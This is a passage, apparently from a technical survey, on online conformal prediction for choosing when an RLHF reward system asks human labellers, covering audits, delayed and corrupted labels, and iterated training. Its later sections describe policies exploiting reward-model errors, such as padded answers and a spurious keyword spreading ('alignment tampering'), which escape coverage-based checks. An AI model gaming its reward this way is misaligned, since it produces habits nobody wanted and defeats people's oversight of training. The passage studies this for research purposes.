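Suppose the boundary between two buckets is 0.8, and the imbalance is 3 in the bucket below it and −1 in the bucket above it. The algorithm then picks the lower bucket with probability 1/4. The two candidate thresholds might be 0.799975 and 0.8, so the prediction set is almost always the same either way. The draw mainly determines which bucket the outcome counts toward.

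The guarantee holds on average over the algorithm's random draws, even if an adversary picks the data. For n comparisons in one combination of group and bucket, the error shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. But with 20 groups and 40 buckets the constant is at least 146, so the bound is uninformative for any combination with fewer than about 21,000 comparisons. Bastani and colleagues believe the large constant comes from their analysis, not the algorithm.

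The theorem also requires that, once the comparison is known, the score is unlikely to fall in any very narrow range. Preference labels violate this condition. If the model gives A a probability of 0.8, the score can only be 0.2 or 0.8. Bastani and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the scores in such cases, which should be harmless here.

### How the methods compare in experiments

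Bastani and colleagues tested MVP against the original adaptive method on 5,283 days of share prices for the chip maker AMD. They defined 20 overlapping groups, the days whose number is a multiple of 1, of 2, and so on up to 20. They added noise to each day's return once for every group it belonged to, so six times for day 12 but only once for day 23. The adaptive method, with a step of 0.005, came very close to the 90% target over all days but fell well short in most of the other groups, by 10–20% according to the paper. MVP was close to 90% in all 20. The groups are artificial, but I would expect the same failure when a single threshold is used for both medical prompts and small talk.

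A second test used scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5. The adaptive method returned the full range of outcomes on most days, and its intervals averaged 1.839 in width, compared with 0.526 for MVP and 0.5 with perfect foresight. This result is evidence against the version that sets its threshold from past scores, which are all lower than the next score. The threshold form with a step of 0.005 would follow such a slow rise easily, with about 100 surplus misses and a miss rate of 11.9%.

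The extra guarantee had little effect on coverage or set size on easy data. On 30,000 ImageNet images, MVP covered 90.2% of labels with 2.14 labels per set, compared with 90.5% and 2.05 for a method designed to produce small sets.

Ramalingam and colleagues then compared their multi-group update with MVP on the share prices, on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, and on census records of 52,794 people from California and Pennsylvania. The 12 census groups were nine racial categories, two sexes and everyone together. The multi-group update approached 90% coverage faster on all three datasets, while MVP did not fully converge in some of the smaller groups. The largest offset stayed below a small constant, so the errors shrank like 1/n, much faster than the theorem's guaranteed rate.

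These runs used a step of 1, and larger steps generally converged fastest. The comparison measured coverage but not the size of the prediction sets. A step of 1 can reach the target with sets that are nearly always full, so faster convergence alone is not a good reason to prefer the multi-group update for deciding when to ask a person.

### Why low regret is not enough

Low pinball loss does not guarantee the right coverage, so existing methods for achieving low regret within overlapping groups do not by themselves guarantee coverage within those groups. Ramalingam and colleagues give a counterexample, which a small change adapts to a target miss rate of 10%. If the scores alternate between 0.3 and 0.8 and the method uses thresholds of 0.28 and 0.78 respectively, every score exceeds its threshold and coverage is zero. But the method's average loss is only 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, while the best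 fixed threshold, 0.8, has an average loss of 0.025, so the method's regret is negative.

The comparison with a fixed threshold is too lenient, because the method can move its threshold with the scores and still stay just below them. This can't happen systematically if the data are independent draws from one distribution and the threshold ignores the prompt, so in that case low regret implies correct coverage. But group methods have to use the prompt. If one kind of prompt always has a score of 0.3 and another always 0.8, a group method can set its threshold just below each score, so low regret doesn't imply correct coverage even with independent data.

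Swap regret closes this gap. For each threshold value the method used, it measures how much lower the loss would have been if one other value had replaced it every time. In the counterexample, replacing 0.28 with 0.3 and 0.78 with 0.8 removes the loss, so swap regret is 0.018 per comparison and does not shrink.

Low swap regret means that each value v is nearly the best constant for the comparisons on which the method used it. So v is near the 90th percentile of their scores, and about 10% of those scores lie above it. Conversely, if the miss rate at v is about 10%, v must be near that percentile, and replacing it with another constant could not reduce the loss much. Both directions need a smoothness condition. The scores must not cluster too tightly, or a tiny error in v could change coverage a lot, and they must not leave wide gaps, or a value far from the percentile could have almost the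 same loss.

Under that condition, Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret is equivalent to coverage at each threshold value. Low swap regret within each group implies multivalid coverage. Low ordinary regret is also compatible with coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that gradient descent with steps proportional to 1/√t can achieve both low regret and gradient equilibrium.

### When the group depends on the prediction

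For escalation, comparisons with single-label sets matter most, because the system judges these on its own. As shown earlier, their error rate can be far above 10% even when the overall miss rate is on target. The multi-group update can't simply include them as another group, because it requires a comparison's groups to be known before the threshold is set, and whether a set has one label depends on that threshold.

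Suppose the other offsets add up to 0.75, the single-label offset is 0.1, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8. If the comparison counts as single-label, q is 0.85 and the set holds both labels. If it doesn't, q is 0.75 and the set is {A}, so either choice contradicts the set it produces.

Multivalid coverage does not control the error rate of single-label sets either. It controls the miss rate across all sets with a threshold near 0.8, and the single-label sets among them can still have a much higher error rate.

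Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, handle groups of this kind by forecasting a candidate set's coverage. They guarantee that forecast and actual coverage approximately agree, including among sets of a given size. The aim is to avoid small sets that miss the true label too often and large sets that contain unnecessary labels.

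With only two possible labels, a 90% target for each set size makes sense only for single-label sets. A developer who adopts it has to give up the overall target. If 200 of 1,000 sets have a single label, the other 800 have both, and 10% of the 200 are wrong, there are 20 misses among the 1,000 sets, or 2%. An update with a 10% overall miss target would keep lowering q to produce more misses.

Selective conformal prediction addresses the same concern by measuring misses only among the cases that a rule selects. *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate* (2019) points out that this kind of guarantee is possible even though a guarantee for each individual case is not. An older correction widens all the reported intervals, and *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control* (2023) gets narrower ones by conditioning on the selection. Its guarantee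 is exact if the selection rule treats the data points symmetrically, but a threshold that depends on the latest outcomes doesn't meet this condition. The CAP algorithm, by Bao and others, and Sale and Ramdas's *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) address selection when data arrive one at a time.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) is the closest match to escalation, and it includes binary classification. Its method updates the threshold only on the selected cases, and in the experiment the share of misses among them stayed close to the target.

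In the running example, a rule like this keeps q at 0.5 or above and changes it only after a single-label set, up by 0.0045 if the set was wrong and down by 0.0005 if it was right. Once q reaches 1, no set has a single label, so q can't rise above 1.0045. The earlier proof then shows that, from a start of 0.6, the number of wrong single-label sets can exceed a tenth of all single-label sets by at most 80.9, on any sequence. Among 10,000 such sets, at most 10.8% are wrong. Among 200, half could be wrong, so the guarantee is as weak when single-label sets are rare as it is when medical prompts are rare.

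The rule can also get stuck. If q rises above the highest probability the reward model gives, every set holds both labels, q stops changing, and people make all later judgments. A better reward model in the next round might justify a lower threshold, but the developer would have to lower it by hand, and each reduction of 0.2 allows another 40 wrong judgments. The rule also requires knowing whether each single-label set was right, even though the system acts on those sets without collecting a label.

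## Labels that arrive only when a person is asked

The long-run guarantee requires knowing, for every comparison, whether the prediction set contained the person's label. A system with escalation collects labels only when the set has two labels or none, and the developer knows the outcome in advance in those cases, because a two-label set always contains the person's label and an empty set never does. The system collects no labels for single-label sets, which are the only ones whose outcomes are uncertain.

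### How escalation lowers the threshold

Suppose q starts at 0.8 and the developer updates it whenever a label arrives. The system asks a person about every comparison in which the model gives neither answer a probability above 0.8. None of these labels can be a miss, so each one lowers q by ηα = 0.0005. After 600 labels, q has fallen to 0.5.

The fall slows near the end because a lower threshold produces fewer two-label sets. If the model's higher probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, q reaches 0.51 after about 3,400 comparisons and 580 labels. By then the system asks a person about only 2% of comparisons.

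When q is just below 0.5, a comparison that the model scores as almost exactly even can still produce an empty set, which raises q slightly above 0.5. A few two-label sets then lower it again. So q stays close to 0.5 regardless of what people would have preferred, and the system acts on the model's prediction nearly every time. If the model is wrong as often as the best automated judge in the study by Lv and colleagues, the true miss rate is about 34%. But the developer's log contains no misses among the first 600 labels and about one in ten after that, so the method appears to be working.

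A cautious developer could count every single-label set as a miss. The original guarantee then limits the system to acting alone on about 10% of comparisons in the long run, so the true miss rate can't be higher than that. This needs no extra labels but adds a lot of unnecessary human work. If the system erred on 28.6% of the comparisons it handled alone, the rate at which two experts disagreed in the same study, it could have acted alone on 35% of comparisons and still met the target. In a round of 10,000, people would therefore make about 2,500 unnecessary judgments.

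### Audit labels and inverse-probability updates

It is cheaper to check a random sample. The system acts on each single-label set as before, but with probability p it also asks a person which answer they prefer. This gives the developer an audit label. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, introduced an update for outcomes that appear only some of the time, which they call intermittent quantile tracking:

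new q = old q + (η/p) × (miss − α) if the system observes the outcome; otherwise q stays the same.

Here p is the probability of observing that outcome, and it may depend on the comparison and on everything before it. It is 1 for two-label and empty sets, and equals the audit rate for single-label sets. At an audit rate of 5%, an audited miss raises q by 0.09 and an audited success lowers it by 0.01. These steps are twenty times the usual size because each audited set represents twenty single-label sets.

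Dividing by p makes the expected change equal to the change the original rule would make if the outcome were known. The system updates with probability p, so the expected change is p × (η/p) × (miss − α) = η × (miss − α).

Without the division, two-label sets would dominate the updates, because the system receives all of their outcomes but only a twentieth of those for single-label sets. If the error rate on single-label sets stayed at 28.6%, q would fall until the system acted alone on about 91% of comparisons, and the miss rate would settle near 26%. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version in which p cancels out of the update. This is harmless if every outcome is equally likely to be observed, but escalation makes some outcomes more likely to be observed than others.

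For a constant step size, the guarantee is

|expected share of misses − α| ≤ (1 + η/p) / (ηT),

where p is now the smallest observation probability. With a 5% audit rate the right side is 220/T, hardly more than the 201/T for full observation. After 10,000 comparisons the expected share is within 2.2 percentage points of the target.

Zhao and colleagues state the bound for the share of misses itself, but their proof averages over the random draws, so it proves the bound only for the expected share. Suppose the first 300 sets all have a single label and the model is wrong every time. The bound as stated would limit misses to 83%, but there is a chance of about one in five million that none of the 300 is audited, in which case q never moves and all 300 are misses.

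The chance that an audit label arrives must also not depend on whether the model was wrong. If labellers skip half of the audits in which the model was wrong, perhaps because those comparisons take longer to read, and the developer leaves q unchanged after each skipped audit, the miss rate settles at 18.2%. User complaints make poor audits because people complain more often when the system was wrong, and nobody knows the probability of a complaint, which is the number to divide by.

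Zhao and colleagues designed the update for robots that learn from a human expert. The robot asks for help when its prediction interval is wide, and otherwise the expert steps in with some small probability. This is close to escalation with audits, except that the robot's requests for help also provide information about misses, because a wide interval can still miss the expert's action. A developer of a language model gets that information only from the audits.

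They also tested the update on share prices and electricity data, revealing the true value only 10% of the time. On Amazon's share price, with a simple autoregressive forecast and the largest step size, dividing by p in the update made the intervals much wider for similar coverage. With smaller steps, dividing by p kept coverage near 90% with tight intervals.

### The noise at a 5% audit rate

If a round of 10,000 comparisons produces 3,500 sets with a single label, people judge the other 6,500. Auditing 5% of the single-label sets adds about 175 labels, or 2.7% more work. If 28.6% of the single-label sets are wrong, about 50 of the audits find a miss.

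The sample introduces chance error into the total. In the original proof, the movement of q counts the misses exactly. With audits it counts each observed outcome 20 times and each unobserved one zero times, so the count is right only on average. A single-label set adds a variance of

(1 − p)/p × average of (miss − α)² = 19 × 0.239 = 4.5.

Over 3,500 sets, the standard deviation is about 126 misses, or 1.3% of the 10,000 comparisons. The original surplus could never exceed 201 misses, but this standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of comparisons and reaches about 490 misses after 15 rounds of 10,000 comparisons. That is only 0.3% of all comparisons, so the miss rate still approaches the target, but the number of surplus misses no longer has a fixed limit.

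Large steps also make the threshold unsteady. The last column of the table uses the same straight-line assumption as before.

| Audit rate | Audit labels per round | Rise in q after an audited miss | Bound on the expected surplus | Chance error in the share of misses | Typical error in the chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 175 | 0.09 | 220 | 1.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 10% | 350 | 0.045 | 210 | 0.9 points | 4.6 points |
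| 20% | 700 | 0.0225 | 205 | 0.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 100% | 3,500 | 0.0045 | 201 | none | 1.5 points |

Reducing η to 0.00025 would bring the unsteadiness at a 5% audit rate back to about 1.5 points. But q would then need about 2,800 comparisons, instead of 138, to halve a gap, and the bound on the expected surplus would rise to 4,020 misses. A small sample can't keep the threshold both steady and fast, but more audits help with both. An audit rate of 20% seems acceptable, since escalation already takes 6,500 labels a round.

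Audits also supply the outcomes for the earlier rule that updates q only after single-label sets. But large steps make that rule more likely to get stuck. For example, if q starts at 0.8, three audited errors in a row raise it to 1.07, and the rule then stops updating it.

### Choosing when to buy a label

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that must either return a prediction set or ask for the label, never both. It therefore never learns whether a set that it used was right. For each comparison, their method does the following:

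1. With a fixed probability it asks for the label and makes no prediction.
2. Otherwise it draws a threshold m at random from a fixed list, favouring those with a good record, and keeps every label whose probability is within m of the highest.
3. After a query, it works out the reward that every threshold on the list would have earned, corrects for the query rate, and updates their records.

The reward for a threshold m is 1 − m × (1 − β) if its set contains the label and 0 if it doesn't. With β = 0.9, a threshold of 0.2 gets 0.98 when its set contains the label. A threshold of 1 always gets 0.9 because its set always includes both labels. A higher β therefore reduces the extra reward for small sets.

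For T comparisons and N thresholds, with a query rate of T^(−1/3), the guarantee is

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln N) + 1) / T^(1/3).

Coverage here is the share of all comparisons on which the method returned a set containing the label, so each query counts against coverage. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 comparisons, the method makes about 464 queries and the bound is 22 percentage points below β, which guarantees only 68% coverage at β = 0.9. After a million comparisons, the gap is 4.7 points. The rate is slow partly because the method also has to compete with the best fixed threshold on the list, judged by the reward. Intermittent quantile tracking has no such guarantee about the size of its sets.

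Skalse and colleagues prove that a query rate that adapts to the input and the past can't improve on a fixed rate in the worst case. A developer can still audit uncertain single-label sets more often, since intermittent quantile tracking allows a different p for each comparison, and this may reduce the noise. But every single-label set needs some chance of an audit, because otherwise some misses would never be detected. The lowest audit rate determines the bound on the expected surplus, so lowering that rate from 5% to 2% raises the bound from 220 to 250 misses.

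Skalse and colleagues' main test on language models used prompts labelled as safe or as one of 13 risk categories. They trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts only. Its accuracy was 78.5% on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 59.1% on 6,404 adversarial rewrites. Their conformal method queried labels for about 5% of the prompts. For the same coverage, it needed larger sets than the original method of Gibbs and Candès, which used every label, but they found the difference surprisingly small. On the rewritten prompts with β = 0.75, going from 8 to 64 thresholds cut the average set from 5.75 labels to 2.99, while coverage fell from 77.6% to 72.1%.

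This setting resembles escalation because acting on a prediction brings no feedback. But its queries are random, while escalation happens when the model is unsure. The method also treats a set with both labels as an ordinary prediction and learns nothing from it, whereas an escalated comparison always brings a label. That label shows whether a lower threshold would have missed, though it can't show whether the current one does. The theorem also assumes data fixed in advance, which iterated RLHF violates because the labels from one round affect the comparisons in the next.

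### Labels that appear only when the set contains them

Other work studies semi-bandit feedback, in which the correct label is revealed only if the prediction set contains it. Otherwise, the feedback shows only that the set missed it. For example, a person might pick the right answer from a list or reply that none of the options is right. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) allows an adversary to choose each case in response to the system's earlier decisions.

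Their algorithm treats each of K possible thresholds as an arm of a multi-armed bandit and draws one at random, favoring those that have done well. When the set contains the label, the algorithm can work out the result for every threshold. When the set misses the label, it can still infer that every stricter threshold would have missed too. These inferences should help it approach the target with fewer observations.

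The theoretical guarantee is weaker than it looks. It limits the excess of the miss rate over the target by the average regret plus a remainder. The regret part is of order √(K log K / T), which for 200 thresholds and 50,000 steps is about 0.15 before constants. The remainder includes

α × miss rate × ((1 − α)/α − successes/misses),

and this simplifies to the miss rate minus α, which is the excess itself. The theorem therefore limits the excess only if that excess shrinks anyway. Yang and colleagues support this with experiments, not with a proof.

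In the ImageNet experiments, which had a target miss rate of 15%, the semi-bandit method's miss rate approached the target even when the score function changed over time. Bastani and colleagues' MVP, which received every label, produced smaller sets. The semi-bandit method also gave larger sets than MVP on measurements of aircraft wing noise, where the target was 10% and the inputs changed after a third of the data. Its miss rate there stayed below the target.

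With only two labels, semi-bandit feedback is full feedback, because if the set was {A} and it missed, the person preferred B. The ordinary adaptive update needs only the miss signal, so it would work unchanged. But a system with escalation lacks that signal for single-label sets.

| Method | Outcomes it observes | Fit with escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | each with a known probability | matches, with p = 1 for escalated comparisons and the audit rate for the rest |
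| Skalse and colleagues | only those of random queries | close, but ignores labels from two-label sets and assumes data fixed in advance |
| Yang and colleagues | a miss signal every time, the label only if covered | does not match, because a single-label set brings no signal |

### Late labels and batches

Even when a label arrives, it may come after the system has made many more predictions. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) study a fixed delay of τ steps, where τ = 1 is the ordinary case. Their update adds each correction to the working level from τ steps earlier, not to the latest one. With a delay of five, the outcome of comparison 1 adjusts the level for comparison 6, whose outcome adjusts the level for comparison 11, and so on, while comparison 2 starts a separate chain. The method therefore runs τ independent sequences, each updated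 with only one outcome in every τ.

Each sequence can have its own surplus of misses, so the bound grows in proportion to the delay τ. With a starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, the number of misses can differ from the target by up to 181 × τ.

This drawback comes from the separate sequences, and a developer can avoid it by keeping a single threshold and updating it as each label arrives. For that version, with scores between 0 and 1, Wang and Simeone (2026) show in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* that the surplus or shortfall is at most 1/η + τ, because the threshold can overshoot only by the effect of labels that have not yet arrived.

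| Delay τ | Separate sequences | Single threshold | Margin after 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 201 | 1.8 or 2.0 points |
| 40 | 7,240 | 240 | 72 or 2.4 points |
| 200 | 36,200 | 400 | none or 4.0 points |

A single threshold can still adjust too late and then overshoot when labels come in batches. Suppose q is 0.8, every set in a batch of 200 has a single label, and the model is wrong each time. The threshold can't change until the labels return, so the system makes 200 errors. The labels then raise q by 0.9 all at once, to 1.7, and the system sends the next 1,400 comparisons to people even if the model has recovered. Capping q near 1 would avoid this overshoot, but the change in q would no longer reflect every miss. If labels return only at the end of a round of 10,000, the bound holds even if every set in that round is a miss.

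How much a delay matters also depends on how long old errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt measure this by dividing the delay by the time it takes the correlation between errors to fall to about 37%. In simulations with 7,000 steps and delays of up to 40, this ratio explained the quality of the intervals well when the errors followed a simple autoregressive process. It explained less when their volatility varied or when the process switched between hidden states. They did not test the ratio on preference data. If the same holds for RLHF, a delay of 200 comparisons probably matters little within a stable round of 10,000. Labels that arrive in the next round are a more serious problem, since they compare answers from an old policy.

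They also extend Gibbs and Candès's result on the average squared gap under a changing hidden state. The result now depends on how much the ideal level moves over the whole delay. If that level jumps by 0.1 once in 10,000 comparisons on average, a delay of 40 raises the best step from 0.0045 to 0.028. The larger step compensates for each sequence updating only once every 40 comparisons.

### Limited labelling capacity

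A labelling team may be able to follow only a few pending cases at once. Wang and Simeone assume that at most K outcomes can be pending, and that the system loses the label of any case it stops following. Their method decides at random whether to follow each case, and for how long. When a label arrives, the update divides by the probability that the method would still have been following the case.

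This probability involves a trade-off. If the method follows too many cases, all K places fill up and it has to turn others away. If it follows too few, each label gets a large weight and the threshold becomes noisy. For arbitrary delays of up to d steps, with the best probability, the expected share of misses differs from the target by at most

1/(ηT) + (2e + 1) × (d/T)^(K/(K+1)).

For 15 rounds of 10,000 comparisons and delays of up to 200, the bound is 23.6 percentage points with one place, 3.4 with four and 2.1 with seven. Following every pending case needs 201 places and gives a bound of 0.3 points, so a few places achieve most of the improvement. Wang and Simeone show that a capacity of order ln(T/d), here about seven, is enough to converge at the same rate as unlimited capacity, though not with the same constant. In their experiments on medical images, question answering, image classification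 and wireless signals, the average loss came close to its target, and did so faster with more capacity.

Their method doesn't follow cases with a full or an empty set, since the loss is already known. With escalation, people still have to judge the two-label comparisons because the system needs a decision, but only the audits inform the threshold. In the round with 6,500 escalations and 175 audits, dropping the audits when labellers are busy would save less than 3% of the work and lose every outcome that could reveal a miss.

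### The recorded vote and the considered preference

All of these guarantees count a miss when the set doesn't contain the label that the person recorded. The person may have clicked the wrong answer, read carelessly, or chosen one that they would reject after more thought. Measured against considered preferences, the count is

considered misses = recorded misses − false misses + hidden misses.

A false miss occurs when the set contains the considered preference but not the recorded vote. A hidden miss is the reverse. The adaptive update controls only the first term on the right-hand side.

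*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) analyses a related problem in which the miss signal can be reversed before it reaches the system. If false misses and hidden misses are equally common, they cancel out in the count. Otherwise, the difference between them adds a bias that more data may not remove. The threshold can also drift out of its usual range if the system accepts impossible signals, such as a miss for a set that contains every possible answer.

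Random reversals make the update too cautious. At a true miss rate of 10%, reversing 5% of the signals produces a reported miss rate of 14%, because there are nine times as many successes to reverse as misses. The update responds by raising q until the reported rate is 10%, and the true rate is then 5.6%. If more than 10% of the signals are reversed, even full sets produce too many reported misses, and q rises without limit. In image classification experiments, the ordinary update covered more than the intended 90%, and its sets grew larger as reversals became more frequent.

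Random slips in votes have a similar but milder effect, because they can create false or hidden misses only on single-label sets. A two-label set contains whichever answer the person records. Suppose that a round has 3,500 single-label sets, complete auditing and 1,000 recorded misses, and that people slip at random in 10% of votes. About 269 of the recorded misses are then false and another 81 misses are hidden, which leaves 813 considered misses, or 8.1% of the 10,000 comparisons. As long as the model is right more often than wrong when it acts alone, the slips make the recorded miss rate higher than the considered one. The developer therefore escalates more than the target requires, but the considered miss rate stays below the target.

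Systematic bias can be much more harmful. Suppose labellers tend to choose the more confident answer even when, after checking it, they would prefer the other. The reward model learns from their votes and predicts the same choice. Suppose also that in 700 of the 3,500 single-label sets, the prediction matches the vote but the labellers would reject that answer on reflection, so all 700 are hidden misses. If the other votes are sound and the recorded misses still total 1,000, there are 1,700 considered misses, a rate of 17%. Among single-label sets, the error rate is 49%, although the recorded rate is 29%. More votes from the same labellers would repeat the bias.

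Wang and colleagues' theory helps little with lasting errors of this kind. When the error pattern is arbitrary but rarely changes, their bound for the ordinary update never falls below 100 percentage points, so it is uninformative. The first of their two repairs ignores the reported signal whenever q is below zero or at or above the highest possible score, because the true outcome is then certain. A system that determines misses by comparing the vote with the prediction set already does this.

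The second repair occasionally uses a full or an empty set, for which the correct signal is known, and checks whether the reported one matches. From these tests it estimates how often signals are reversed. If the probability of a random reversal is r, it replaces the reported miss, which is 0 or 1, with

(reported miss − r) / (1 − 2r).

When r = 0.05, a reported miss counts as 1.056 and a reported success as −0.056, which gives the right value on average. In the image experiments, both repairs brought coverage close to 90% with smaller sets than the ordinary update produced.

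These tests would not detect a wrong answer. Whichever answer the person records, the correct signal is "no miss" for a full set, which contains both A and B, and "miss" for an empty set. To detect a wrong answer, the developer needs a second judgment of the same comparison. Asking the same person again can reveal random slips, and the formula can then correct for them on single-label sets if the slip rate is about the same everywhere. Asking again does not reveal a stable bias, because the labeller gives the same biased answer both times.

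To find hidden misses, the developer could ask an expert to examine each of the 175 audited comparisons more slowly. If a fifth of the single-label sets contain a hidden miss, as in the example, the estimate from one round would have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to reveal the problem. The expert should not see the first vote or the model's prediction, because either could carry the same bias into the second judgment.

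## When training the policy causes the drift

Iterated RLHF causes part of its own drift. An error in the reward model shapes the next policy, which can change the data that should reveal the error. Careful labelling does not remove this problem, because the policy determines which comparisons the labellers see.

### The argument from continual correction

There is a reasonable case for not worrying much about this. Any proxy for human judgment will be wrong somewhere, so what matters is how far a policy can exploit an error before labellers catch it. In iterated RLHF, the KL penalty slows changes to the policy, and the next comparisons use answers from the new policy, so people label the answers that training has made common. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, labellers see padded answers and reject some of them, and the refitted reward model stops rewarding padding.

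Leaving the reward model fixed is clearly worse than correcting it continually. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a policy trained against a fixed reward model usually improves by people's standards for a while and then often gets worse, even as its reward keeps rising. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward model learned to tell a policy's answers from human demonstrations. When the researchers froze that model, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Refitting it to the policy's recent answers suppressed this shortcut to higher reward. The experiment used demonstrations instead of preference labels, and the benefit for answer quality depended on which features the reward model could use, but continual correction should prevent this kind of failure.

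Even in theory, the correction can miss errors. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) credits iterated RLHF with success in the Claude and Llama models, but notes that the standard procedure finds new answers passively, through the policy's randomness. A label can therefore expose an error only if the policy happens to produce the relevant answer when the developer samples comparisons.

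The long-run coverage bound seems to strengthen the argument because it also holds when a policy trained to get high rewards generates the sequence. If the refitted reward model keeps mispredicting labels, the misses raise q and the system asks people more often.

But the update changes only q, and the policy trains on rewards, which do not depend on q. A rising threshold therefore does not slow the policy in exploiting a reward model error unless the developer adds a rule, such as stopping a round once q has risen by 0.1. A rise of that size takes 20 surplus misses. Experiments are needed to determine whether fresh labels correct the reward model in time.

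### Experiments with repeated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested the correction directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the labellers, so they could measure the "true" reward of any answer. The policy had 410 million parameters and trained against much smaller reward models, mostly with 70 million. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, labelled them, refitted the reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every design with eight random seeds.

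In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats (the unit when KL is computed with natural logarithms). In the fourth round, true reward stayed positive at that distance if the policy had restarted from the original checkpoint each time. The gap between the reward model's rewards and the true rewards narrowed over the rounds, but the gains levelled off after the third, and some over-optimisation remained under every design. Average rewards also hid part of the problem. When the researchers compared the full distributions of the two rewards, the mismatch grew again in every round once the policy had moved far enough.

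Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, and restarting the policy was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's endpoint over-optimised again in round two, and their average true reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Policies restarted from a point between the old and new policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

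This is good evidence for continual correction under favourable conditions. The simulated labellers never changed their standards, and the models were tiny by current measures. The restarts also qualify the result, because fresh labels repaired the reward model but did not always repair a policy that had already exploited it.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can even reinforce the errors. In one simulation, an answer was a point in ten dimensions and its true quality was known exactly. The reward model, a small neural network, trained on the 50 most recent examples, with five new ones in each of 4,000 iterations. The standard policy approached the best answer and then moved away from it, despite a constant supply of correct feedback. Further tests showed that this is most likely when the reward model is too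 small to represent true quality, and that a larger one can help substantially.

Their remedy trains the policy to account for the next refit of the reward model. If retraining lowers the reward of an answer from 2.0 to 1.6, the earlier model probably overrated it, so the policy receives a penalty proportional to the drop of 0.4. They tested a version for pairwise comparisons on a language model with a billion parameters over 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest adjusted reward. Another language model then compared the final policies on 817 questions about common misconceptions. The remedy won 242 comparisons against standard iterated RLHF, lost 201 and tied 374.

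A second version won by 440 to 256, but it used the simulated labeller's preferences to choose among the eight answers, which the standard method could not do. The smaller margin is therefore the fairer measure. The experiment also retrained only the last layer of the reward model, and this limited capacity may have made the standard method look worse than it would in practice.

### When the labels are right and the policy still goes wrong

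Both studies concern reward models that mispredict people's preferences. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) describe a failure that can occur even when the predictions are correct. They trained a language model so that its better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. Judges preferred those answers for their quality, but preference labels don't record the reason for a choice, so the reward model learned to favour the keyword as well. Training the language model with that reward model then made the keyword appear in almost every answer.

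The researchers then tried five rounds of iterated RLHF. Each additional round used new answers to 2,560 prompts, and another language model judged them. The keyword spread as fast in rounds two and three as in round one. It spread more slowly in round four, but the improvement was substantial only in round five. By then most new comparisons had the keyword in both answers, so it no longer distinguished the preferred answer from the other. Answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

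Such a reward model need not cause any extra misses, which is a problem for a conformal method. The model correctly predicts that people will prefer the answer with the keyword, so the threshold q need not rise while the policy acquires a habit that nobody wanted. Hahm and colleagues built the link between keyword and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether similar links arise in ordinary training.

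### Tests with preferences that change

The studies above keep the judges' standards fixed. Son and colleagues instead changed the preferences and trained the policy once on a fixed dataset. Their method multiplies a comparison's weight by a constant below 1 for every time step since its collection. With the constant at 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

The first test was fully synthetic, with 100 time steps and 20 comparisons at each step. Preferences stayed constant for the first third of the time, changed gradually for the second, then stayed constant again. Over ten random seeds, the standard method predicted current preferences worst. A method that discarded old comparisons eventually did as well as the weighted one, but needed more training steps.

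The language-model tests used Llama-2-7b-chat. One dataset simulated opinions shifting gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The weighted method predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. In other datasets, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model to another after 50, 65 or 80 steps. The weighted method's advantage reached 20% when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. With no drift, it matched the standard method.

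The late switch shows why the weights help. If preferences change after step 80 of 100, only a fifth of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so an unweighted method mostly learns the old ones. With a constant of 0.95, that fifth gets about 65% of the total weight.

Better tracking reduces escalation, though perhaps not by much. If the comparisons that the system judges alone are no easier than the rest, raising its accuracy from 55% to 60% increases the share it can judge from 22% to 25% at a 10% target. The accompanying theory also assumes that the developer knows a limit on the total drift and has enough comparisons from every time step. Son and colleagues' experiments did not test the loop between policy and reward model, because the policies never produced the next comparisons.

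### Five rounds with 2,000 comparisons each

Suppose a developer runs five rounds of 2,000 labelled comparisons each and observes every outcome. Over all 10,000 comparisons, the miss rate must be within 2.01 percentage points of the 10% target. For a single round, the same bound allows a difference of 10.05 points, so one round can have a miss rate of about 20%.

The table gives two possible runs, both starting from q = 0.6.

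| Round | Misses in run 1 | q after the round | Misses in run 2 | q after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 (8.5%) | 0.45 | 195 (9.75%) | 0.575 |
| 2 | 170 (8.5%) | 0.30 | 195 (9.75%) | 0.550 |
| 3 | 170 (8.5%) | 0.15 | 195 (9.75%) | 0.525 |
| 4 | 170 (8.5%) | 0.00 | 195 (9.75%) | 0.500 |
| 5 | 400 (20%) | 1.00 | 300 (15%) | 1.00 |
| All | 1,080 (10.8%) | | 1,080 (10.8%) | |

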